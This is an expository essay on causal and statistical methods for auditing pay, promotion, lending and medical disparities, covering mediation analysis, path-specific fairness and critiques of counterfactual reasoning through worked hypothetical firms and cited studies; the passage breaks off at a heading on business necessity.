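Yu and Elwert make assumptions only about the treatment, not about the effects of sex. Among people of the same sex with the same recorded characteristics, those who received the treatment must be comparable to those who didn't, and there must be some of both. The two-grade firm fails the second requirement because it has no low performers in grade 2. Its pay records therefore can't show what a low performer would earn there, and the auditor would have to get this from the firm's pay scale.

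They also offer a conditional version, which compares promotion only among people who share certain earlier characteristics. If the characteristic is true performance, this measures the cost of promoting women less often than equally good men. At the two-grade firm that cost is $6,000, which can be calculated from the records because high-performing women are in both grades. With a sound measure of quality, an auditor could use the conditional version to tell Firm A from Firm B. But the auditor has to choose the characteristics. If the only measure of performance is a rating by the same managers, the conditional version will treat any bias in the rating as a real difference in performance.

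### The case for a plain description

The simpler methods are still useful to an auditor who makes no causal claim. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, notes that an Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, unlike a mediation analysis, need not assume that one variable comes before another. IZA World of Labor's *Identifying and measuring economic discrimination* lists among the advantages of decompositions that they identify factors relevant to a pay gap, such as differences in education, but warns that the results depend on the choice of reference group. Even Yu and Elwert allow that researchers who doubt the causal assumptions behind their decomposition can treat its components as descriptions.

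A description also needs little data. Oaxaca and Sierminska note that Kitagawa's method requires only the shares and rates in each category, and that a regression version can also work from summary statistics. An employer could therefore publish the number and average pay of men and women in each grade, and outsiders could do the calculation without seeing individual salaries.

From those figures, an outsider would correctly conclude that women at the two-grade firm earn at least as much as men within each grade, and that the gap comes from how many women reach grade 2. The labels "between grades" and "within grades" would be clearer than "explained" and "unexplained". A reader who saw a $7,000 gap between grades would naturally ask how the managers decided whom to promote.

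## Can mediation analysis separate direct from indirect effects?

A decomposition describes a pay gap. *Mediation analysis* uses much the same arithmetic to make the causal claim that part of the gap arises because sex affects grade and the rest arises in some other way. If this is right, an auditor knows how much of the gap to blame on the managers and how much on the payroll office. But the claim depends on assumptions that grades and ratings usually violate.

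### Three effects and one formula

As before, let G be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, M a person's grade and Y their pay. M(g) is the grade the managers would give a person of sex g, and Y(g, m) is what that person would earn as sex g in grade m. E[ ] means the average over all employees.

- *Controlled direct effect*: E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)]. This is how much more people would earn as women than as men if the firm put everyone in grade m.
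- *Natural direct effect*: E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))]. This is how pay would change if the payroll office treated people as women while each person kept the grade they would get as a man.
- *Natural indirect effect*: E[Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]. This is how pay would change if the managers graded people as women while the payroll office treated them as men.

James Robins and Sander Greenland introduced the natural indirect effect in 1992, according to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025). Judea Pearl gave the definitions in this counterfactual form in 2001, in *Direct and Indirect Effects*. He also showed that the total effect of a change from man to woman equals the natural direct effect of that change minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change. In a linear model without interactions, the total effect is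 the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), because it requires the managers to treat someone as a man and the payroll office to treat the same person as a woman. Pearl's *mediation formula* estimates the effects from ordinary records instead:

direct effect = Σ [E(Y | G=1, m) − E(Y | G=0, m)] × P(m | G=0)

indirect effect = Σ E(Y | G=0, m) × [P(m | G=1) − P(m | G=0)]

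Here P(m | G=0) is the share of men in grade m. An auditor with records of other relevant characteristics applies the formula separately to each group of people who share them, then averages the results across groups.

At the two-grade firm with the $5,000 bonus, women earn about $1,429 more than men in grade 1 and the same as men in grade 2. Half the men are in grade 1, so the formula gives a direct effect of 0.5 × $1,429, or about $714 in women's favour. Subtracting the reverse indirect effect of $6,714 gives the correct total, −$6,000. But the true direct effect is zero, because the payroll office ignores sex. The formula gives the same result as the decomposition at women's pay rates, with the same error.

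Recording performance corrects the $714 figure, because men and women with the same grade and performance earn the same. The auditor could also ask the reverse question of whether women would earn more if the payroll office treated them as men in their current grades. The auditor can't answer this from the records for the 200 unpromoted women, because they have no male counterparts in grade 1. A regression would still produce an estimate for them, but only by extrapolating from other people.

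### Testing the assumptions on a rating

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists the conditions Pearl used to justify the formula. They apply among people who share the same recorded characteristics:

1. Nothing unrecorded affects both group membership and the outcome.
2. Nothing unrecorded affects both the mediator and the outcome.
3. Nothing unrecorded affects both group membership and the mediator.
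4. The outcome a person would have as a member of one group, at a given value of the mediator, is unrelated to the value the mediator would take if they belonged to the other group.

Statisticians often call conditions like these *sequential ignorability*. Suppose the mediator is a manager's performance rating and the outcome is promotion. The first and third conditions are fairly safe to assume, because an audit by sex has few true confounders.

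The second is much harder to defend. Good work and a manager's liking for an employee both raise the employee's ratings and chance of promotion, and the rating is usually the employer's only record of either.

The error can be large. At Firm A, where managers mark women down, women lose $5,000, all of it through grade. Suppose Firm C has the same managers, but its payroll office ignores grades. It pays $24,000 for each unit of quality and pays every woman $5,000 less than a man of equal quality, so none of the loss runs through grade. Yet if pay at Firm A also varied enough for unrelated reasons, the two firms could have identical records of sex, grade and pay. For each firm, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of +$1,000 and an indirect effect of −$6,000, which is wrong for both. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, state the general result that when the mediator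 and the outcome share an unrecorded cause, the data can still determine the total effect but not the indirect effect.

The fourth condition can fail even if the auditor records everything. Suppose managers give women fewer prestigious projects, and these projects raise both an employee's rating and, because executives notice them, the chance of promotion. Sex then affects a common cause of the mediator (the rating) and the outcome (promotion). *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* explains that leaving out such a cause confounds the relationship between mediator and outcome, but that controlling for it in the usual way is also wrong because group membership affects it.

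At Firm B, for example, women arrive with lower quality, which reduces their performance pay within a grade by $2,000, and the payroll office adds $2,000 to every woman's pay.

| | Effect of sex bypassing grade | Effect of sex through grade |
|---|---|---|
| True effects | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Estimates without quality | +$1,000 | −$6,000 |
| Estimates holding quality fixed | +$2,000 | $0 |

Holding quality fixed reduces the indirect effect to zero, because men and women of equal quality get equal grades. It also removes the $2,000 that women lose in performance pay, so the direct and indirect effects no longer add up to the total gap of −$5,000.

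This is normal in research on inequality. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points*, a paper on children's health and development, says such causes can be expected "almost always", because people's socio-economic circumstances affect nearly everything else in their lives.

### Disparities that neither effect explains

Another difficulty with audits by race is that race is associated with things it did not cause, such as where a person's grandparents lived, and these can also affect the outcome. Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, therefore split an observed disparity into direct, indirect and *spurious* parts, and call the result the *causal explanation formula*.

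Let G now be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white applicants, M their financial record and Y denial of a loan. Y(0) means the outcome if a person had been white throughout, with whatever financial record would have followed. The gap in denial rates is the sum of three differences:

- Spurious: E[Y(0) | G=1] − E[Y | G=0]. This compares Black applicants, had they been white, with actual white applicants.
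- Indirect: E[Y(0, M(1)) | G=1] − E[Y(0) | G=1]. This gives Black applicants their actual financial records but has the lender treat them as white.
- Direct: E[Y | G=1] − E[Y(0, M(1)) | G=1]. This has the lender treat them as Black.

Each step starts where the last one ended, so the parts always add up to the raw disparity. In Zhang and Bareinboim's example, a company hires only people with more education, and education makes people less religious. Believers therefore get fewer jobs, but changing an applicant's religion would not change the hiring decision. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, and the whole gap is spurious. "Spurious" means only that group membership does not cause the gap, which may or may not be fair.

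They also simulated a process with almost no raw disparity because the direct and indirect effects, each about 80 percentage points, cancelled out. An auditor who looked only at the raw disparity would have seen no reason to investigate.

Plečko and Bareinboim made the method easier to apply. Their *standard fairness model* requires the auditor only to sort variables into the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. The auditor does not need to know how the confounders affect one another or how the mediators affect one another.

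They also measure effects within smaller groups, because averages can hide discrimination. In one of their examples, a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. The natural direct effect averages zero over all applicants. Among the female applicants, who are more often young, being a woman lowers the chance of a job by three to four points. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) also splits up the spurious part.

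The problem with ratings remains, because an auditor who estimates the three parts from ordinary records must still assume that no unrecorded factor affects both the mediators and the outcome.

### Asking for less

Some methods avoid the fourth condition by estimating *interventional effects*, which replace the grade a particular person would have had with a random draw from a group's grades, much as Jackson and VanderWeele do when they give women the men's distribution of grades. *Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (2022) explains that auditors can estimate these effects even if group membership affects a recorded common cause of the mediator and the outcome. But the interventional direct and indirect effects need not add up to the ordinary total effect.

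Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proposes that a measure of indirect effects should be zero whenever no individual is affected through the mediator. Interventional effects can fail this test. Suppose half of a firm's women work in a department where managers give all women low ratings, but ratings don't affect pay. The other half work in a department where everyone gets a high rating, which is worth $10,000. No woman loses money because of her rating. But if each woman's rating were drawn at random from all the women's ratings, half the women in the second department would get a low one and lose $10,000. The interventional indirect effect would be an average loss of $2,500 per woman. Drawing ratings within each department would avoid the error, if the auditor knew that departments mattered.

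*Sequential g-estimation* estimates only the controlled direct effect. At Firm B, an auditor who had recorded quality would regress pay on sex, grade and quality and find that a grade point is worth $10,000. The auditor would then subtract that amount per grade point from everyone's pay and compare women's and men's remaining pay without controlling for quality. The difference would be zero, which is correct, but this doesn't mean that the payroll office ignores sex, because the $2,000 supplement exactly offsets the performance pay that women lose. The method still requires a record of quality and a regression that correctly describes how grade affects pay.

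A more cautious approach is *partial identification*, which reports bounds like those Knox and colleagues calculated for police use of force. Arvid Sjölander derived such bounds for natural direct effects in 2009. *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes that these bounds require no assumption about the causes of the mediator and can sometimes rule out a direct effect of zero.

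Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, applied the idea to COMPAS, software that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. African-American defendants were about 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The estimated spurious effect of race was between 23 and 28 points, and the direct and indirect effects were exactly zero. For age, the spurious effect could have been anywhere from −26 to +32 points.

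The range for race is narrow only because of the causal graph. Rho and colleagues built the graph using a search algorithm and their own assumptions, and it contains no path from race to a defendant's charge, prior record or score. The spurious effect therefore had to equal the whole gap, apart from sampling error. Plečko and Bareinboim use the same dataset but treat prior offences and charges as mediators that race may affect. This is far more believable, since a criminal record depends partly on whom the police stop and arrest.

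### A 2026 study of mortgage denials

Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, studied 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022. Lenders denied 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. Using a sample of 30,000 applications, Rajamanickam estimated that race had a total effect of 7.9 percentage points on the denial rate. The estimated interventional direct effect was 1.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 3.6. The estimated indirect effect was 6.1 points, of which 2.4 came through debt-to-income ratio, 1.6 through credit score, 1.4 through income and 0.7 through loan-to-value ratio.

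Rajamanickam accepts that unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, affect both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions, but claims to identify the interventional effects without assuming that such factors are absent. The proof does not support this claim, because one step equates the denial rate if all Black applicants had a certain debt ratio with the denial rate among Black applicants who actually have it. These rates are equal only if nothing unrecorded affects both debt and denial.

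The two-grade firm is a counterexample. Performance is equally distributed between men and women, so the firm meets all of the study's stated conditions for identifying the effects. With sex in place of race and grade in place of finances, the study's formula for the direct effect gives the same $714 as before, but the true interventional direct effect is zero.

The study also calls 1.9 points a conservative lower bound on direct discrimination. But the estimate would be too high if lenders took savings into account and Black applicants had less saved than white applicants with the same recorded finances.

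The credit scores are a further weakness. The public mortgage data did not include them, so Rajamanickam inferred them from the interest rates lenders charged on approved loans and the reasons lenders gave for denying others. If a lender charged Black borrowers more than equally creditworthy white borrowers, the inferred scores would be worse for the Black borrowers, and the analysis could attribute the lender's discrimination to the borrowers' finances. Rajamanickam treats errors in the inferred scores as ordinary measurement error that probably makes the indirect effect too small. But these errors depend on the lender's decisions, so they could bias the result in either direction.

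Neighbourhood is also a problem, because the study adjusts for each census tract's income and minority population as if these came before race, while acknowledging that race may affect where people live. It would be safer to read the 1.9 points as the gap that remains after adjusting for these particular variables. The study instead calls the direct effect disparate treatment and the indirect effect disparate impact, legal terms that imply much more than an adjusted gap.

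### Automating the analysis

Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, present FairMind, a tool that does the calculations for the standard fairness model. The user uploads a dataset and says which variables are confounders and which are mediators. The software computes the effects, and a language model turns the numbers into a report. Leaving the calculations to the software has advantages, because when Berarducci and colleagues gave a language model the raw records of 395 students, it miscalculated the total effect.

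The tool can't check the user's labels, however, and its results depend heavily on them. Berarducci and colleagues ran it twice on a well-known dataset of US census records, to explain why women were more likely than men to have an income of $50,000 or less:

| Confounders | Mediators | Raw disparity | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Hours worked | about 19 points | Direct effect of about 16 points |
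| Relationship, native country | Hours worked, occupation | 17.4 points | Spurious effect of 16.8 points |

They took the second result to mean there was no substantial discrimination. Nearly all of the spurious effect came from the variable "relationship", which records a person's place in the household. In the standard version of this dataset, the variable's values include "husband" and "wife". A person's sex largely determines which of the two applies, so relationship can't be a confounder that comes before sex.

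The formula also requires estimates of what female husbands and male wives would earn, but the data contain hardly any such people. FairMind adds one artificial observation for every possible value of a variable so that no combination is empty. For combinations with no real people, this sets the probability of a low income at one half. Much of the comparison between men and women therefore depends on these artificial observations.

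An employer could make the same mistake with grades. If an auditor at the two-grade firm labelled grade as a confounder, the tool's formulas would give a total effect of about $857 in favour of women and a spurious gap of $6,857 in favour of men. The language model could not correct this, because its instructions restrict it to the variables and numbers it receives.

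## Which causal paths should count as unfair?

Even an auditor who could estimate every effect without error could not tell from the estimates which effects are unfair. Suppose women lose $5,000 through their grades at both Firm A and Firm B, at Firm A because managers mark them down and at Firm B because they join with less of the quality that the grades reward. Many people would condemn Firm A and excuse Firm B, although the loss is classed as an "indirect effect" at both.

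In *path-specific fairness*, the auditor first draws every route by which group membership could affect the outcome, such as sex → grade → pay or sex → quality → grade → pay, and marks each one as acceptable or unacceptable. This marking is a moral or legal judgement, for example about whether business needs justify a requirement. The auditor then measures the effect along the unacceptable routes, and someone designing new software can try to remove that effect.

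### Four ways to treat a rating

Suppose Firm A's managers also rate each employee, and again mark every woman down by 0.5. Software then scores employees for promotion using only this rating. One woman is rated 1.0 and would have been rated 1.5 as a man.

The strictest well-known method is *counterfactual fairness*, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to another group and experienced all the consequences of belonging to it. To check this, the auditor uses the person's record to infer the background factors that group membership did not cause, changes the group, and recalculates everything that follows. The woman's rating would become 1.5, so software that gives her a score of 1.0 fails. Software always passes if it uses only information that group membership does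 not affect.

The promotion software may need to know an employee's sex to pass a test of counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. People of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so pricing by colour alone overcharges them. In a linear model, a regression on both colour and race is counterfactually fair, because the race term cancels the part of the preference that comes from race. Similarly, the promotion software could add 0.5 to women's ratings only if it knew which employees were women.

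Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead. A *resolving variable* is one that group membership influences in a way the auditor accepts. A *proxy* is one that should not influence the decision, such as a name. From what they call the sceptic's viewpoint, every route from group to decision is suspect unless a resolving variable lies on it. From the benevolent viewpoint, a route is suspect only if it passes through a proxy.

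The woman keeps her score of 1.0 if the auditor calls the rating a resolving variable. If the auditor calls it a proxy instead, the software must give the same score whatever the rating, and since the rating is its only input, everyone scores the same. With more inputs, scores could still differ. Suppose the software also used the size of each employee's last bonus, which rises by β for each rating point. If it gave the bonus a weight of λ, it would have to give the rating a weight of −βλ, so that the rating's direct effect on the score cancelled its effect through the bonus.

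Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, classify entire causal paths as acceptable or unacceptable. In their example, a construction agency may use a strength test that women fail more often, but may not count an applicant's sex or number of children against them. They fit the model that best matches the data while keeping the unacceptable effect close to zero. However, the formula they print for this example constrains the path through the strength test, which they had just called acceptable, so a designer who copied it would remove the wrong effect. Because real applicants come from the unfair world, the method averages over the possible values of the affected variables instead of using each applicant's own values. In the promotion example, everyone would again get the same score.

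They also tried the method on the COMPAS data, predicting who would reoffend. For illustration, they treated the direct effect of race on the prediction as unfair, but not its effect through prior convictions. The direct effect multiplied the odds of predicted reoffending by 1.3. Constraining this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, compared with 64.0% when they dropped race. But the constraint does not correct for any effect of biased policing on prior convictions.

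Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that averaging discards useful information about the individual. They instead correct the affected variable by estimating how much of the woman's rating came from the unacceptable route and subtracting that amount. Her score becomes 1.5, and a woman with a rating of 1.2 gets a score of 1.7.

| Method | The woman's score |
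|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | 1.5 |
| Rating as a resolving variable | 1.0 |
| Rating as a proxy | The same as everyone's |
| Nabi and Shpitser, with the route through the rating unacceptable | The same as everyone's |
| Chiappa and Gillam, with the same route unacceptable | 1.5 |

Chiappa and Gillam removed the direct effect of sex, and its effect through marital status, from income predictions on a standard dataset. Their predictions were about 79% to 80% accurate at the better stages of training, compared with 72% for Nabi and Shpitser's method. With more training, accuracy fell to 74%, no better than a classifier that ignores the data. These comparisons are of limited use because they measure accuracy against real incomes, which include the effects that both methods try to remove.

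In the promotion example, the correction of 0.5 comes from the average gap between men's and women's ratings. If Firm B's managers rated people accurately, its ratings would have the same gap, and both correcting methods would also add 0.5 there. This correction is right under counterfactual fairness, which counts the whole effect of sex as unfair, including any part caused by schools. Firm B might reply that it should not have to correct for the schools. In a related result, Kilbertus and colleagues proved that even when the auditor has chosen the resolving variables, no criterion based only on the statistical pattern of the records can generally detect the discrimination they want to rule out.

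People also disagree about whether a particular path is unfair. Kusner's group and Chiappa and Gillam both treat the effect of sex on admission through department choice at Berkeley as acceptable, and Kusner's group does so because applicants control their own choice. Bickel and colleagues thought that upbringing and education had steered the women's choices. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that if the auditor accepts the path through department choice, and no unrecorded factor links that choice to admission, the path-dependent version of counterfactual fairness reduces to testing whether sex and admission are unrelated within each department. By the same reasoning, an auditor who accepts the path through grade is back to comparing men and women within grades, and the two-grade firm without the bonus passes.

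### The recanting witness

Sometimes an auditor can mark the routes clearly but still can't measure them separately. Suppose that an employee's project affects their rating, and that executives also notice it when they decide on promotions:

- sex → project → rating → promotion
- sex → project → promotion

The auditor accepts the second route but not the first. To isolate the first, the auditor has to imagine that a person's rating reflects the project they would get as a woman, while the executives see the project the same person would get as a man. No one's record contains both projects. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls a variable like project a *recanting witness*, because it resembles someone who gives one account and then takes it back. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved that, in a graph with no hidden variables, data can identify a path-specific effect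 if and only if there is no recanting witness. Shpitser later extended the rule to graphs with hidden common causes, according to *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020).

Two hypothetical firms show why the data are not enough. At both, half the men and half the women get a prestigious project. Of the employees on prestigious projects, 80% get a high rating, compared with 20% of those on ordinary projects. Both firms promote everyone who has both a prestigious project and a high rating, which is 40% of each sex.

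At the first firm, managers give the prestigious projects to assertive employees of either sex. At the second, managers give them to assertive men and unassertive women. At both firms, half the men and half the women are assertive, but nobody records which employees are, so the firms have identical records.

At the first firm, sex doesn't affect anyone's project, so the effect along the first route is zero. At the second firm, an assertive employee would get a prestigious project as a man and an ordinary one as a woman. If the rating alone reflected the woman's project, the chance of promotion would fall from 80% to 20%. Unassertive employees would get an ordinary project even as men, so they would not be promoted in either case. Averaged over all the second firm's employees, the effect along the first route is a loss of 30 percentage points.

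Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, study a related quantity, the share of individuals whom a treatment leaves worse off. At the second firm, 40% of women were not promoted but would have been as men, and another 40% were promoted but would not have been as men. At the first firm, both shares are zero. Yan and colleagues show that even a randomized trial can only bound the number of people a treatment harms directly or through a mediator, because it never reveals both outcomes for the same person. In one of their examples, nobody is worse off overall, although the direct route harms half the people and the indirect route harms the other half. They study harm to individuals, such as patients given a new drug, rather than fairness between groups, but the second firm has the same problem.

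Nabi and Shpitser suggest three ways to proceed when the data cannot identify an effect. The auditor can collect the missing information, which at these firms means recording assertiveness. The auditor can also estimate the combined effect of a larger set of routes, but this is a safe upper limit only if all the routes change the outcome in the same direction. At the second firm, the combined effect of both routes through projects is zero, because a gain of 30 points along one cancels the loss along the other. If neither option works, the auditor can report bounds, and *PC-Fairness* (2019) gives a method for calculating them for path-specific effects. Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the graph until the effect becomes identifiable, which they call "redefining success".

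A narrower question, whether managers give women lower ratings for the same projects, may be easier to answer. It concerns only the path sex → rating → promotion, so project no longer has to take two values for the same person. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) sets out the assumptions needed to identify this kind of effect when the witness is recorded, then studies cases where it is hidden. No experiment can directly check one of these assumptions, which concerns how variables in different counterfactual worlds relate to each other.

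### One rating with two influences

The difficulty is often that a single arrow in a causal graph combines fair and unfair influences. Suppose women's ratings at a firm average 0.5 lower than men's. Women have less experience on average, which the firm may fairly count, and this accounts for 0.2 of the gap. The other 0.3 is a penalty for being a woman. A graph with only sex, rating and promotion has one arrow from sex to rating, which represents both influences.

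If the auditor marks the route through the rating as acceptable, the audit doesn't count the markdown as unfair. If the auditor marks it as unacceptable, Chiappa and Gillam's method adds 0.5 to every woman's rating, which is 0.2 too much. Their method keeps the information in a rating that is unrelated to sex, but it can't separate the markdown from the rest of the sex-related difference.

The auditor has to split the arrow from sex to rating by adding experience to the graph. The auditor can then accept the route sex → experience → rating → promotion while counting sex → rating → promotion as unfair. If executives also look at experience directly, there is no recanting-witness problem as long as the auditor accepts both routes out of experience. A regression of rating on sex and experience would estimate the markdown at 0.3, provided nothing unrecorded distorts the comparison. But if the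 firm's managers decided who got the chance to gain experience, the arrow from sex to experience may need splitting as well.

How a rating is used matters as much as where it comes from. Nabi and Shpitser point out that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. Although the arrow from sex to the test result is the same in both cases, an auditor has to decide for each job whether it counts as unfair.

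### Pulse oximeters in intensive care

A measuring device makes a good test case because its errors are easier to define than a manager's bias. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen through the skin and tend to read too high for dark-skinned patients, so a patient can have dangerously low oxygen while the reading looks safe. In *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked whether these errors affect how often and for how long Black and white patients receive invasive ventilation.

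The researchers used 37,222 intensive-care admissions from hospitals across the United States, recorded in the eICU database, and 4,897 from a Boston hospital, recorded in MIMIC-IV. Each patient had stayed at least 24 hours and had at least one oximeter reading followed within five minutes by an arterial blood test, which is more accurate. Age, sex and earlier health were the confounders. The graph had two sets of mediators. W contained laboratory results and vital signs, and V contained the oximeter reading, the arterial measurement and the difference between them.

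The target was the effect of race that enters through V without first passing through W:

effect through V = E[Y(Black)] − E[Y(Black, V as if white, given W as if Black)]

Here Y is either ventilation or its duration. The second term refers to a hypothetical Black patient with the same laboratory results and vital signs, but the oxygen measurements that a white patient with those results would have.

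| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the rate of ventilation, in percentage points | −0.21 (−0.23 to −0.19) | −0.46 (−0.56 to −0.36) |
| Effect on the duration of ventilation, in hours | +2.3 (2.2 to 2.5) | +7.4 (6.9 to 7.9) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the oximeter bias has little influence on whether doctors ventilate a patient and more influence on how long they do so. They also find that leaving out W could make the disparity look larger or even reverse its direction.

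The intervals, which come from 500 resamplings of the data, are surprisingly narrow for samples of this size. If they describe the precision of the average over those resamplings rather than the spread between them, the conventional intervals would be about 22 times wider, and all four would include zero.

V also contains the arterial measurement, which records the patient's real oxygen level and which doctors ought to act on. If Black and white patients with similar laboratory results differ in their true oxygen levels, the estimate includes that difference along with the device's error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that V includes variables that are "not intrinsically unfair", but defend including them because race affects the discrepancy through the oxygen measurements. The estimate is therefore better described as the effect through all the oxygen measurements than as the effect of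 biased oximeters.

They also warn that the method fails if W and V share a hidden common cause. Severe lung disease could easily be one, since it affects both oxygen levels and other measurements. Selection is another concern, because the study includes only patients whose doctors ordered an arterial blood test. If a falsely reassuring oximeter reading makes a doctor less likely to order the test, the patients the device harmed most may be missing from the data.

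### Do causal criteria select bad policies?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) accept that a designer might know all the causal effects, but object to the consequences of using them to define fairness. They imagine a college that sees only applicants' race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect scores both through real preparation and through things like access to test coaching. The college considers the coaching route unacceptable, and requires that changing an applicant's race along that route not affect their chance of admission.

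This can force the college to admit applicants by lottery, with the same chance for everyone. If the applicant with the highest chance of admission had been of a different race along the coaching route, they might have had any of a range of scores. The average chance over those scores must equal the applicant's actual chance, which is the maximum, so each of those scores must also give the maximum chance. If every score is possible, everyone in the other group must therefore have the maximum chance, and the same argument in reverse extends this to everyone in the first group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

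The lottery result depends on applying the rule to every combination of recorded characteristics and on the counterfactual scores varying widely, and neither condition always holds. At Firm A the markdown is exactly 0.5 for every woman, so the firm could satisfy the rule by promoting men with ratings above 1.5 and women with ratings above 1.0. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such constant effects exceptional, and they are probably right about real managers.

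They also prove a broader result that covers less strict versions of the rule. Under fairly mild conditions, a policy that satisfies path-specific fairness almost always has an available alternative that everyone who values both academic success and diversity would prefer, however they weigh the two. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, an alternative policy produced more graduates and admitted more students from the disadvantaged group. Someone who cares about fair treatment for its own sake could still prefer the constrained policy.

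This objection is serious for software that forces an unfair effect to zero at the last step, but much weaker for audits. An auditor who finds that managers mark women down by 0.5 can recommend changing how managers rate people, which removes the bias without the need for a promotion rule that compensates for it.

### Can anyone vary only race or sex?

A US appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in a discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this way of thinking is mistaken because calling an act discrimination both describes and judges it, so a counterfactual comparison can't detect discrimination by itself. Detecting it also requires an account of what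 the racial category means in society and a moral theory of what is fair given that meaning.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal graphs. The usual Berkeley graph has one arrow from sex to department and another from sex to admission. To separate the two effects, the analyst must assume *modularity*, meaning that changing one causal mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status. If expectations about which subjects suit women are part of that status, an analyst who removes them is no longer studying the same status.

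The same difficulty arises when a firm's managers reward unbroken service. An auditor might treat a career break to raise children as an effect of sex and control for it. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the expectation that women will take such breaks may be part of what it means to be a woman at that firm, so controlling for breaks would leave out much of what the audit should examine.

An auditor who accepts the causal approach still has to choose the counterfactual. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7. His white counterpart might have a 3.7, a 3.9 if adjusted for the racial gap at Jamal's school, or a 3.82 at a nearby white school if adjusted for the national gap. Both gaps are real, but neither determines which counterpart is fair to Jamal. *Disparate Causes* argues that people judge the outcome first and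 then draw the graph to match. That may often be true, but drawing a graph still requires them to state which influences they are excusing, so others can dispute the choice.

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) instead uses *backtracking* counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws fixed and trace a hypothetical change back to differences in earlier circumstances. This avoids the isolated change to sex or race that modularity is supposed to permit.

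A more common reply is that auditors can vary what a decision-maker perceives. Nilforoshan and colleagues credit this approach to James Greiner and Donald Rubin, and cite changing the name on a job application and hiding an applicant's appearance as examples. Kilbertus and colleagues similarly distinguish race or sex from proxies such as names, which an experimenter can change.

To test whether managers mark down work because of an employee's gender, an auditor could give them identical samples under men's and women's names and compare the ratings. To test a promotion committee for bias, the auditor could give it identical files, including the ratings, under men's and women's names and compare its decisions. Neither experiment requires anyone to imagine an employee living a different life. However, the experiments can't measure the effects of schooling or a career break, and a manager may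 judge a stranger's work differently from the work of someone they know.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment, so their studies could establish or discredit a discrimination claim in court. An experiment at the wrong stage could unfairly discredit a valid claim. For example, a test of the promotion committee alone could clear Firm A despite its managers' markdown.

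## When is it right to compare people with the same risk?

An experiment with identical files can show whether a decision-maker treats people differently because of race or sex, but not whether the facts in those files deserve the weight they get. Duke Power, the company in *Griggs*, applied its diploma requirement to everyone, so an experiment that changed only the applicant's race would have found nothing wrong.

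A regression that controlled for the diploma could also have missed the problem. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) uses the legal scholar Ian Ayres's term for this error, *included-variable bias*. It comes from controlling for a factor with no legitimate bearing on the decision, whether or not the audited system produced the factor.

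*Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a later version of the same work by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, turns the case into a small model. The company promotes nobody without a diploma. For employees with a diploma, the chance of promotion rises steadily with experience, from 0% for the newest to 100% for the longest-serving. Black and white employees are equally experienced. If 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, the company promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees. Controlling for experience alone leaves the full gap of 20 percentage points, but also controlling for the diploma reduces it to zero.

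Dropping every doubtful control doesn't solve the problem, because some of them matter to the decision. If a bank considers payment history and the auditor doesn't, the bank can appear to discriminate even when it is fair. Most factors are also less clear-cut than the diploma in this model. A real diploma probably predicts job performance slightly, so an employer could be right to consider it and still give it far too much weight.

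### Business necessity

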